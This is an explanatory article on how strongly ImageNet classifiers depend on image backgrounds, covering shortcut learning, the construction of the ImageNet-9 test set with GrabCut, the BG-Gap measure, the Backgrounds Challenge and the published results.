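# Testing how much ImageNet classifiers rely on image backgrounds

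## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cow" or "snorkel". Most classifiers are neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled photographs, and ImageNet has been the standard collection for more than a decade. People photograph objects where they usually are, so pictures of one class tend to share a setting, such as grass for cows. A network trained on these pictures can learn the setting along with the object, and may then mislabel the object when it appears somewhere else. Researchers have built many tests of how strongly a network's labels depend on the setting. The tests differ in what they measure, because "relying on the background" can mean at least three things.

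### ImageNet and its labels

ImageNet holds over 14 million photographs, organised by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. From 2010 an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each showed the right object. Since 2012 the subset has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

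Each image has only one label, but a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the image alone doesn't show which of the two is the label. The contest therefore allowed a classifier five labels per image and counted the image as correct if one of them matched (top-5). Top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of images whose highest-scored label is correct. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

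The ImageNet contest has ended, but top-1 accuracy on the dataset's validation images is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The best model they tested reaches about 91%. They also relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images show objects from more than one class. This matters for any study of backgrounds because a network that predicts the class of a real object behind the labelled one is scored as wrong.

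Besides labels, the organisers supplied bounding boxes. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that covers the visible parts of an object. Every validation and test image has boxes, and so do about 40% of the training images. The boxes were for a second task, in which a program had to locate the object as well as name it. The organisers added this task in 2011, soon after the contest began, to check that programs learned the look of the object "rather than its image context". In the average class, the object takes up 35.8% of the picture, which leaves a lot of background.

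### Why training picks up the setting

During training, a network scores each of the 1,000 labels for every image. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the correct label scores higher next time. Nothing in the procedure marks which pixels belong to the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between image and label can improve accuracy if it also holds in new images. So if grass predicts the label "cow", the network can learn to use it, just as it can learn to use horns.

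In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcut" for a rule of this kind, which does well on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. They demonstrated it with a small network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position. It scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once the shapes changed places. An ordinary test set cannot expose such a rule because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same patterns. ImageNet's validation images have the same weakness, since the organisers gathered them in the same way as the training images.

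*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, a 2022 paper, describes altering photographs until a classifier labelled them "tench", a freshwater fish. Human fingers appeared in some of the results. Many of ImageNet's tench photographs show someone holding the fish. Altering photographs towards the label "white shark" produced cage bars, because divers photograph sharks from cages.

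It is harder to say how common such cues are. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, divided the features that a network uses into core ones, which are always part of the object, and spurious ones, which merely tend to occur with it, like fingers with a band-aid. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extended this to all 1,000 classes by having online workers judge five features for each. The workers called 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, or about one in eight, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature.

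### Foreground, background and context

The foreground of an image is the set of pixels that show the labelled object. The background is every other pixel, including those that show other objects. Context is the information about the object's class that the background carries. A blank wall, for example, is background that carries almost no context.

A spurious feature can also be in the foreground. Graffiti on the side of a freight car is foreground by this definition, though it isn't part of what makes something a freight car. Conversely, the background can help identify an object. A diver's face is background in a photo of a snorkel, but a snorkel in use is nearly always next to a face, and a person who saw only a short length of tube would want to see the face too. *Hard ImageNet*, by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, singled out snorkel and 14 other classes because all five of the features inspected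 for each class were spurious.

Bounding boxes separate objects from backgrounds imperfectly. Some studies, such as *Corner Cases* (2025), treat everything outside the box as background, which is convenient but counts the grass between a cow's legs as foreground. Annotators also miss objects. If a picture shows two dogs and only one has a box, blacking out that box leaves a whole dog in the "background", and a network that then outputs "dog" has recognised the remaining dog. Xiao and colleagues removed such pictures from their test set by hand.

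### Information, influence and need

Saying that a classifier relies on the background can mean three things. The first is that the background contains information about the class. This is a fact about the photographs, and a researcher can establish it by showing that some network beats chance when given only backgrounds. The second is that the background influences a particular model, so that changing the background while keeping the object changes the label. The third is that the model needs the background, so that it fails on the object without a helpful setting. Invented outputs of three classifiers for one photograph of a cow show how one claim can be true without another.

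| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow |
| Grass without the cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel |
| Cow on plain grey | cow | cow | dog |

Suppose three models have all learned to associate grass with cows. Model A uses this association only when no animal is visible, so changing the background never makes it mislabel a cow. Model B mislabels a cow on sand but can still identify one when the background is removed. Only Model C needs a grassy background to identify a cow. All three would have the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

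A correct guess from the background alone, as in the second row, is weak evidence that the classifier used the background when the cow was present. A standard ImageNet classifier has no label for "none of these", so it must pick one of its 1,000 classes even for an empty field, and "cow" may be the most sensible one available.

Influence and need are also easy to confuse in practice. Xiao and colleagues count an image as requiring its background if a model labels the full photograph correctly but mislabels the same object on a random background. By that rule, Model B would count as needing the grass, even though the sand caused its error.

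### When context is worth using

People also use context, often with good reason. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) describes how surrounding objects help a viewer identify a partly hidden object. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) measured how much context helps. They marked the position of one object, showed the picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked viewers to type a word for the object. Some viewers saw the whole photograph and others saw only the rectangle around the object. For the smallest objects, about 16 to 32 pixels across in a picture 1,280 pixels wide, accuracy was 14% without context and 4.7 times as high with it. For the largest objects, accuracy was 67% without context and only 1.1 times as high with it.

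Even those largest objects were under 300 pixels across and filled roughly a twentieth of the picture's area, whereas the typical ImageNet object fills a third. If the pattern carries over, people should seldom need the background to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs, and a classifier that often needs it works differently from a person.

Context can mislead people too. When Zhang and colleagues pasted an object into a scene from another class, viewers did worse than when they saw the object alone. These results for small objects seen at a glance don't fit the claim in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) that people are very good at using context when it helps and ignoring it when it confuses. The claim may be true of people who have time to look.

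Whether a classifier should use context depends on what else the image shows. When the object is blurred, distant or half-hidden, the setting may be the best evidence. Relying on the setting becomes a problem when it overrides an object in plain view, or when the object is absent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) collected web photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds and eucalyptus without koalas that ImageNet models labelled "hummingbird" and "koala". One of the feeders had bees on it, so the ImageNet class "bee" would have been a correct label.

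### An early test with and without objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, were among the first to separate object from background across all of ImageNet. They trained copies of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, on different versions of the images. One copy was trained on the original photographs, another on objects cut out along their bounding boxes, and a third on backgrounds with every box painted black. The background training set contained 289,031 images, after they dropped those in which the object's box covered more than half the picture. They then tested every copy on every version of the 50,000 validation images. The figures are top-1 accuracies.

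| Training images | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects only | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The background network scored 14.41% without any object, against 0.1% for chance, so ImageNet backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. Ordinary networks don't necessarily use all of it. The copy with ordinary training scored only 3.83% on the same backgrounds. The information also adds little once the object is visible. Zhu and colleagues combined the background network with their best object network, which had trained on cut-out objects plus the photographs that lacked boxes. Accuracy rose only from 61.29% to 62.52%, so most of the information in the background was already available from the object.

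Zhu and colleagues also compared AlexNet with people. Since few people can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they merged the classes into 127 and gave volunteers 256 images, at around two minutes an image. The volunteers were more accurate than AlexNet on objects (81.25% against 75.32%) but less accurate on backgrounds (18.36% against 41.65%). Zhu and colleagues conclude that people and networks have different mechanisms for understanding an image. The comparison is uneven, though, because the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of images with the object blacked out, and the volunteers had no such training. It shows that a network can become better than people at guessing from the setting, which is again a result about the information in backgrounds.

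The black rectangles are a weak point of the design. Xiao and colleagues object that large black patches introduce biases of their own. These could raise or lower the scores. The network trained on whole photographs never saw such patches in training, so its 3.83% may understate how well it can use backgrounds. The network trained on images with the patches can use their outlines, which show the size and proportions of the missing object, such as tall and narrow for a bottle. The objects-only network scored 1.44% on backgrounds, fourteen times chance, which is consistent with this kind of leak, though objects without boxes could also explain it.

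### Three ways to test reliance

Later tests have kept to three strategies, and each has its own way of going wrong.

The simplest test is to remove part of the image. Removing the object tests whether the rest of the image contains information the classifier can use to identify it, but something has to fill the hole. Moayeri and colleagues tried three fillings: grey in the exact shape of the object, a grey box, and a box tiled with a neighbouring piece of background. With all three, a network called DeiT still output the missing object's class for more than half the images, so the outline of the hole cannot be the whole explanation. But these were the 15 classes with the strongest cues outside the object, and the rate was several times lower on 20 more typical classes.

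Removing the background instead tests whether a classifier needs it. Volkov and colleagues cropped each validation image to its largest annotated object, and the accuracy of eight recent models fell by 5.6 to 11 percentage points. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because a prediction on a full photograph counted as correct if it named any object in the image, while a prediction on a crop had to name the cropped object.

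A second strategy tests for influence by replacing the background and keeping the object. ImageNet-9, the test set that Xiao and colleagues built, does this by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists artifacts of pasting that include unnatural lighting, object boundaries, sizes and positions. People seem to be sensitive to such artifacts. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an object's original scene helped viewers more than another scene of the right kind with the object pasted in. Bomatter and colleagues avoided pasting by rendering household scenes in a 3D simulator, where they could lift a mug 25 centimetres off the table or move it to an unlikely place, but the resulting images are not photographs.

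The remaining strategy is to take new photographs, rather than edit existing ones, so that the setting is unrelated to the object. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in randomly assigned rooms. But they also varied the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so a drop in accuracy on ObjectNet cannot be attributed to the backgrounds alone.

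## How does ImageNet-9 separate objects from their backgrounds?

ImageNet-9 (IN-9) is a set of ImageNet photographs in eight versions: the originals, and seven altered versions that lack the object or the background or have a different background. Xiao and colleagues released it in 2020 and published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Researchers still use it; in *DECAF*, for example, Lei You (2026) ran 72 classifiers on it to study how their outputs respond when only the background changes. Such a study depends on how cleanly Xiao and colleagues separated the objects from their backgrounds, which they did with a few fairly simple image-processing steps.

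### Choosing the photographs

Too few ImageNet images have bounding boxes to fill 1,000 separate classes, so Xiao and colleagues merged classes that share an ancestor in WordNet. For example, "beagle" and "collie" both became "dog". This gave nine broad classes covering 370 of the original 1,000: dog (116 ImageNet classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35), insect (27), instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). WordNet also counts dogs as carnivores, but the carnivore class here includes only other carnivores, such as cats and bears.

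Broad classes make the task easier. After ordinary ImageNet training, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, correctly labels 77.6% of ImageNet's validation images and 96.2% of the unaltered IN-9 images. Broad classes also hide some effects of the background. If a new background changes the label from "beagle" to "collie", the prediction still counts as correct because both are dogs.

Xiao and colleagues used only images with exactly one bounding box, which leaves no doubt about which object is the foreground. Most images with boxes meet this condition, but it excludes herds and flocks. Classifiers usually receive a cropped photograph, so the team also dropped images whose box would lose half or more of its area in the crop. For the versions that show only a background, they dropped images whose box filled over 90% of the frame, because little background would have remained.

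Finally, they randomly discarded images from the larger classes until all nine classes were the same size. That left 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, or 45,405 and 4,050 in total. The larger training set, IN-9L, doesn't require bounding boxes and has about four times as many images.

### Cutting out the object with GrabCut

ImageNet's bounding boxes usually include some background around the object, and the dataset has no pixel-level outlines. Xiao and colleagues therefore cut out objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that Carsten Rother, Vladimir Kolmogorov and Andrew Blake published in 2004. The free software library OpenCV includes it. GrabCut normally starts from a rectangle that a person draws around the object, but ImageNet's bounding boxes can replace that rectangle.

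Pixels outside the rectangle count as background throughout. Pixels inside it start as foreground, and GrabCut then corrects them by repeating two steps. It first fits one statistical model to the foreground colours and another to the background colours. It then relabels the pixels inside the rectangle to make this cost as low as possible:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i -\log p(z_i \mid \text{label of } i) \; + \; \gamma \sum_{(i,j)} e^{-\beta \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}$$

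Here $z_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$, and the second sum runs over neighbouring pixels with different labels. The first term is large when a pixel's colour is unusual for its label. The second penalises every stretch of boundary between foreground and background, but penalises it least where neighbouring colours differ sharply, so the boundary tends to follow visible edges. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the boundary term, and $\beta$ adjusts for the picture's contrast.

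In a photo of a brown dog on a lawn, the foreground colour model at first includes green, because the corners of the box contain grass. But green is much more common outside the box, so the first relabelling assigns most of that grass to the background. The next foreground model then contains less green, and the next cut is cleaner. The process stops when the labels no longer change.

GrabCut uses only colours and edges, so it can go wrong when an object matches its surroundings, like a green lizard on a leaf. Xiao and colleagues dropped every image on which the GrabCut function failed. They also checked the test set by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or kept a large part of the old background. Camouflaged animals are therefore probably rarer in the test set than in ImageNet as a whole. The training images were not checked by hand, so a network trained on the altered versions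 learns from rougher cut-outs than those in the test set.

Foregrounds can also be found without the boxes. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) used a neural network that marks the most conspicuous part of a picture. They used the resulting cut-outs to alter training images, and report that the method tolerates considerable errors in the outlines. A test set needs more accurate outlines, because a strip of old background left around an object may help a classifier identify it.

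### Filling the hole

Where an object was removed, Xiao and colleagues left the area black in some versions and filled it with background from the same photograph in others. To fill it, they found the largest horizontal or vertical rectangular strip entirely outside the object's bounding box, covered a whole frame with copies of the strip, and used the result to fill the box.

Suppose a photograph is 400 pixels wide and 300 high, and the box runs from 150 to 300 across and from 60 to 240 down. The strip to the left of the box has 150 × 300 = 45,000 pixels, the one to the right has 30,000, and those above and below have 24,000 each. The left strip is the largest, so it is used to fill the box, and everything outside the box stays the same.

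The result often has visible seams and repeated patterns. Learned inpainting, in which a neural network generates plausible content for the hole, would look more natural. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because the network may have learned the associations they wanted to remove. If flowers in its training photographs often had insects on them, it might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. They add that such methods can be slow, and inaccurate when the hole is large, as in many ImageNet pictures.

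The tiled pictures also serve as the new backgrounds in the composites. Each composite therefore places a cut-out from one photograph on a background with a tiled patch where another object used to be. The cut-out may hide the patch completely or leave some of it showing.

### The eight versions

| Version | What stays | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | Nothing | How accurate is the classifier on ordinary photographs? |
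| Only-BG-B | Everything outside the box | The box is black | Can it find the class from the background? |
| Only-BG-T | Everything outside the box | Tiled background covers the box | Can it still do so without a black rectangle? |
| No-FG | Everything outside the object's outline | The object is a black silhouette | Does the object's shape help? |
| Only-FG | The object | The background is black | Can it recognise the object with no setting? |
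| Mixed-Same | The object | The background comes from another image of the same class | How accurate is it on composites with a fitting background? |
| Mixed-Rand | The object | The background comes from a random class | How accurate is it when the background has no link to the class? |
| Mixed-Next | The object | The background comes from the next class in a fixed order | How accurate is it when the background always points to a wrong class? |

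Xiao and colleagues illustrate the versions with a photograph of an insect and the labels given by a ResNet-50 pre-trained on the full ImageNet. Only-BG-B has a black rectangle in place of the insect, Only-BG-T has a tiled patch, and No-FG has an insect-shaped hole. The network correctly labelled the original "insect", and gave the same label when it had only the background.

The other four versions show the insect. The network was right when the insect was placed on the background of another insect photograph (Mixed-Same) or a randomly chosen one (Mixed-Rand). It was wrong on Mixed-Next, which uses a background from a musical instrument photograph because "instrument" follows "insect" in Xiao and colleagues' list of classes. It was also wrong on Only-FG, which shows the insect on black. So the network could label this photograph correctly from the background alone but not from the insect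 alone. However, an all-black background is unusual and may have contributed to the Only-FG error.

An advantage of Mixed-Next over Mixed-Rand is that each class always gets backgrounds from the same other class, so a researcher can check whether a wrong answer matches the background's class. Lei You uses Mixed-Next to count the images whose predicted label switches from the object's class to the background's.

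### Why the BG-Gap starts from Mixed-Same

The main measure that Xiao and colleagues derive from these versions is the BG-Gap:

$$\text{BG-Gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

A pre-trained ResNet-50 scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The difference between the two, its BG-Gap, is 6.0 percentage points. A classifier that ignored the background would have a gap of about zero.

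The BG-Gap is the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. Measured from the original photographs, on which the same network scored 96.2%, the drop would be 19.9 points, over three times as large. But 13.9 of those points are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the new background still belongs to the right class. Some of that loss may come from the background, since another dog's setting can suit a particular dog badly, but the processing also changes the picture. Xiao and colleagues report that compositing leaves rough edges around the object and small traces of its old background. Both versions contain these artifacts, so subtracting one score from the other should remove their effect, provided that they lower accuracy as much on a fitting background as on a random one.

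In the background-only versions, a covered box can reveal the object's size, as with Zhu and colleagues' black rectangles. To measure this effect, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Only-FG, which contains no backgrounds, and tested it on backgrounds without objects. It scored about 23%, compared with 11.1% for guessing among nine classes. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background doesn't help identify the object either, scored about 15%. A score slightly above 11.1% on Only-BG-B or Only-BG-T therefore doesn't prove that a classifier recognised the setting.

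### How precise is the gap?

A different set of 4,050 photographs would give a slightly different BG-Gap. The typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ images. For ResNet-50, it is 0.60 points on Mixed-Same and 0.67 on Mixed-Rand. If the two versions contained unrelated objects, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.67^2} = 0.90$ points, and a 95% interval would run from about 4.2 to 7.8 points.

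In fact the objects are the same. Lei You matched the versions by their foregrounds and obtained 4,050 complete sets. An object that a network recognises on one background is usually easier to recognise on another as well, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Let $b$ be the share of objects that the network labels correctly only on Mixed-Same, and $c$ the share that it labels correctly only on Mixed-Rand. The gap is then $b - c$, and its standard error is

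$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

The two accuracies give only the difference between $b$ and $c$, which is 6 points here. The standard error would be 0.37 points if $b$ were 6% and $c$ were zero, and 0.62 points if they were 11% and 5%. The true standard error is therefore probably between 0.4 and 0.9 points, and chance cannot explain a gap of 6.0 points.

Small differences between models are more easily explained by chance. This matters for papers such as *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), which ranks models by BG-Gap. Without an image-by-image comparison of their answers, a one-point difference between two models may be due to chance. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs, which can give two networks of the same design different gaps.

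### Can a random background come from the right class?

If the random class can be any of the nine, about 450 of the 4,050 Mixed-Rand images have a background from the object's own class, as Mixed-Same images do. These images would not contribute to the accuracy difference between the two sets, so the BG-Gap would be only 8/9 of the full effect of switching to a background from another class. For ResNet-50, the full effect would be 6.0 × 9/8, or about 6.8 points.

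Descriptions of Mixed-Rand differ on whether the background can come from the object's own class. Xiao and colleagues describe the background as coming from "a random class" in their paper and from "a different random image" in their blog post. Neither phrase excludes the object's own class, but *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) describes the background as coming from "a different random class".

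A random background can apparently come from an image of the same class as the object. Xiao and colleagues write that the random backgrounds give no information about the correct label. That is strictly true only if the object's own class is included, since otherwise every background would rule out one class.

The published scores also fit better if one Mixed-Rand background in nine comes from the image's own class. A network trained on Only-BG-T, which had to learn from backgrounds, scored 45.8% on Mixed-Same, 11.5% on Mixed-Next and 17.1% on Mixed-Rand. Without own-class backgrounds, Mixed-Rand should be about as hard for this network as Mixed-Next. With one in nine, the expected score is 45.8/9 + 11.5 × 8/9, or 15.3%, which is much closer to 17.1%. This isn't conclusive, because the next class in the list may mislead the network more than an average class would. For ResNet-50, the correction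 is under a percentage point, about as large as the sampling error.

### From 1,000 labels to nine

A network trained on IN-9L has nine outputs, one for each class. A pre-trained ImageNet network has 1,000, so its predictions have to be mapped to the nine classes. The simplest way is to take the highest-scoring label and look up which of the nine classes it belongs to. If it is one of the 630 labels that belong to none of them, the prediction counts as an error.

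Lei You instead converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities and adds them up within each group. The two rules can give different answers. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog on a bench a probability of 0.30 for "park bench", 0.25 for "beagle" and 0.30 in total for other breeds. The first rule gives "park bench", which is wrong, while the second gives "dog", with a probability of 0.55.

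Xiao and colleagues do not say in the paper which rule they used, and the choice matters most for images without an object. A network with nine outputs that guesses at random is right 11.1% of the time. Under the first rule, a network that picks one of 1,000 labels at random is right only 4.1% of the time on average. This makes it harder to compare the two kinds of network by their scores on Only-BG-T.

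Scores can differ even between networks with the same name. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) list a ResNet-50 with 86.2% on Mixed-Same and 78.9% on Mixed-Rand, a BG-Gap of 7.3 instead of 6.0. They took some of their ResNet-50 results from earlier reports. Sampling error cannot explain the difference if the test images were the same, so the trained network, the translation rule or the images must have differed. BG-Gaps are therefore safer to compare within one paper than between papers.

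### The Backgrounds Challenge

The BG-Gap is an average over randomly drawn backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also released the Backgrounds Challenge, a public test of the worst case. As *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes it, each foreground stays the same while an adversary picks the background from another image, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on the resulting composites. The adversary is a search for the background most likely to make the classifier fail.

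The challenge is a severe test because a classifier fails on an object if even one background causes an error. The eight other classes have 450 test images each, which would allow up to 3,600 backgrounds per object. If each background had only a 0.1% chance of causing an error, independently of the rest, the classifier would be right on all 3,600 with a probability of 0.999 to the power of 3,600, or under 3%. Real errors aren't independent, since some backgrounds cause them repeatedly, but the example shows how a classifier can do well on Mixed-Rand and badly in the challenge.

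Xiao and colleagues' headline figure is that 87.5% of foregrounds have at least one background that makes the network output the background's class. This criterion differs slightly from accuracy, because mislabelling an object as some third class lowers accuracy but doesn't count towards the 87.5%.

*Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* gives the chance level as 11.1%. A classifier that always answered "dog" would score exactly that, because no background could change its answer. One that guessed afresh for every composite would score close to zero, because it would almost certainly misclassify each object on at least one background. Paul and Chen could therefore report 3.78%, well below that chance level, for a large convolutional network called BiT. BiT can recognise objects, but it misclassifies nearly all of them on at least one background.

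Wizwand's *Image Classification on Background Challenge (BGC)*, an online table of published results, lists four ResNet-50 scores from January 2021. Ordinary training gave 25.9%. The best result, 36%, came from using extra data, ReLabel (which corrects the labels of the training images) and CutMix (which pastes a piece of one training image into another). *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* reports 22.3% for one ResNet-50 and 32.7% for another with a better training procedure. It also reports 17.6% and 21.0% for two vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches. The two ResNets have the same design but differ by 10.4 points, so a ranking of designs by challenge score may reflect how well the networks were trained rather than how they were designed.

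The name of the challenge can also mislead. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) uses "ImageNet-9 Background Challenge" for the seven altered versions, with no adversary choosing the backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet-50's scores of 76% on Mixed-Rand and 22% against the worst background can therefore be reported under almost the same name.

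## How much do classifiers rely on backgrounds when these are removed or swapped?

The first ImageNet-9 results date from 2020, and newer models have since outperformed the networks tested. The results are still a useful starting point because Xiao and colleagues measured reliance in all three senses: how much information backgrounds contain, how much they influence the predicted label, and how much a network needs them.

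### Training on backgrounds alone

Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images without objects to measure how much information the backgrounds contain. They reported accuracies of about 40 to 50%, depending on what replaced the object. Guessing among the nine classes would give 11%.

| Training images | Accuracy on the same kind of image | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
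| Only-BG-B (black box) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Only-BG-T (tiled box) | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| No-FG (black silhouette) | 70.9% | 48.9% |

The 70.9% stands out because a silhouette shows the object's shape, which is part of the foreground. The tiled version tests the background most fairly, although a visible patch can still reveal the object's size.

Networks with ordinary training also learn much of this information. A ResNet-50 trained on the unaltered IN-9 photographs scored 40.5% on Only-BG-T. Its margin over chance was three-quarters of the specialist network's. In the 2016 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an ordinary AlexNet's margin was only about a quarter of the specialist's. The black boxes in that experiment's images may explain part of the difference. On Only-BG-B, which also has black boxes, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 32.9% and the specialist 54.3%, so the ordinary network's margin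 fell to half of the specialist's.

Networks trained on the full ImageNet did much worse on Only-BG-T, scoring 12 to 21%. But they choose among 1,000 labels instead of nine, so their lower scores don't show that they learned less about backgrounds.

### Swapping the background

Relying on the background is harmful only when it changes the label a classifier gives to an object in plain view. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect with the BG-Gap, the drop in accuracy when a random background replaces a fitting one. The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 percentage points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five trained on IN-9L. ResNet-50's gap differed greatly depending on its training images.

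| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| The smaller IN-9 training set | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |

The ImageNet and IN-9L networks are equally accurate on photographs and almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. Their BG-Gaps differ because the IN-9L network is 7.6 points more accurate when the background fits the object. A network can therefore have a larger BG-Gap because fitting backgrounds help it more, rather than because unfitting ones hurt it more.

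Both networks also label about three-quarters of the objects correctly on random backgrounds. A network that ignored the objects would score about 11%. So the background influences these classifiers, but the object usually determines the label.

Some recent models have gaps of a similar size. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of using captioned pictures to train an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. A simple classifier trained on ordinary IN-9 photographs then used those numbers to choose among the nine classes. Accuracy was lower on Mixed-Rand than on ordinary photographs by 17.2 points with the paper's new method, and by 18.1 and 18.7 points with two established methods, SigLIP and InfoNCE. Accuracy also fell by 6 to 7 points on Mixed-Same, and subtracting that drop leaves BG-Gaps of 11.3, 11.1 and 12.1 points, respectively.

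The new method therefore has the smallest total drop, while SigLIP has the smallest BG-Gap. A difference of 0.2 points means little with 4,050 test images, but the reversal shows that the choice of baseline can change the ranking when scores are close. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* reports a much smaller gap of 2.4 points, its lowest, for a model that locates the object and masks out the rest of the picture.

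### Do a third of images need their background?

Xiao and colleagues also report that a standard classifier requires the background for about 35% of images. They got this figure by comparing a network's answers on three versions of each image: the full photograph (Original), the background alone (Only-BG-T), and the object on a random background (Mixed-Rand), which stood in for the object alone. They named each combination of right and wrong answers.

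| Category | Full photograph | Object on random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BG Required | right | wrong | right |
| BG+FG Required | right | wrong | wrong |
| BG Fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| BG+FG Fools | wrong | right | right |
| BG Irrelevant | right or wrong | same as for the full photograph | either |

The 35% combines "BG Required" and "BG+FG Required", which differ only in whether the old background would have been enough by itself.

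The weak point is using Mixed-Rand to represent the object alone. A random background removes the helpful setting but usually also adds a misleading one, as with the cow mislabelled on sand.

The published accuracies give an idea of how much this matters, because the categories have to satisfy a simple equation:

$$\text{share required} - \text{share fooled} = \text{accuracy on photographs} - \text{accuracy on the stand-in}$$

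"Share fooled" here covers both "Fools" categories. For the network that gave the 35% figure, the right-hand side is 85.95 − 53.58, or 32.4 points, which fits 35% required and roughly 3% fooled. The same network scored 63.23% on Only-FG, which shows the object on black. Using that score as the stand-in would make the difference 22.7 points. Even this may be too high, since photographs rarely have black backgrounds and the network may fail on them because they are unfamiliar.

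The same network is 12.2 points less accurate on Mixed-Same than on the original photographs. By the same rule, at least 12% of images would "require" their original background, even though the new background comes from another image of the same class.

The 35% also comes from a fairly weak network, a ResNet-50 trained on only the 45,405 images of the smaller training set. Xiao and colleagues don't give the figure for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but we can bound it from the network's accuracies. It classifies 96.2% of photographs and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand images correctly, so at least 19.9% of images must be right as photographs and wrong on Mixed-Rand. The share can't exceed 23.7%, the network's whole error rate on Mixed-Rand. So even under the original rule, a better-trained network of the same design "requires" the background for about 20% to 24% of images.

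Lei You uses a cleaner comparison for single images, pasting the same object onto a fitting background and a random one. An image counts as background-reliant if the model labels the object correctly on the fitting background, but the random background changes the label or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. Because both images are composites, the pasting is much less likely to explain the change. However, the random background can itself mislead the model, so the rule shows that the background influences the prediction, not that the model needs a fitting background to recognize the object.

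"BG Fools" is a much smaller category, at about 3% of images. Its name suggests that the photograph's own background caused the error, and in Xiao and colleagues' examples, the network gave the photograph and the background alone the same wrong label. The network mislabeled 14% of photographs, so swapping in a random background corrected about a fifth of its errors. A few of those corrections may be luck, because any change to a picture can change a low-confidence prediction, whether it was right or wrong. Backgrounds seldom mislead a network on ordinary ImageNet photographs because most objects appear in their usual settings.

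### Backgrounds chosen to cause errors

Tests with random backgrounds measure the average effect. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst case and found that 87.5% of foregrounds had at least one background that fooled the classifier (rounded to 88% in the conference version of the paper).

Each foreground was tested with many backgrounds, and a single background is much less likely to cause an error. On Mixed-Next, where each object gets one background from a wrong class, the IN-9L-trained ResNet-50 mislabelled 28.8% of images, including errors unrelated to the background's class.

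Some backgrounds, however, cause many different objects to be misclassified. For each background from an insect photograph, Xiao and colleagues counted how many foregrounds from the other eight classes the same network labelled "insect" when placed on it. Most of these backgrounds rarely caused the error, but the worst one caused it for 52% of foregrounds. The network mislabelled 66.55% of foregrounds on at least one insect background, fewer than 15 points more than on the worst background alone.

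Luck cannot explain much of the 52%, because with about 3,600 foregrounds from other classes, the standard error is under one percentage point. An attacker with this one background wouldn't need to search again for each new object.

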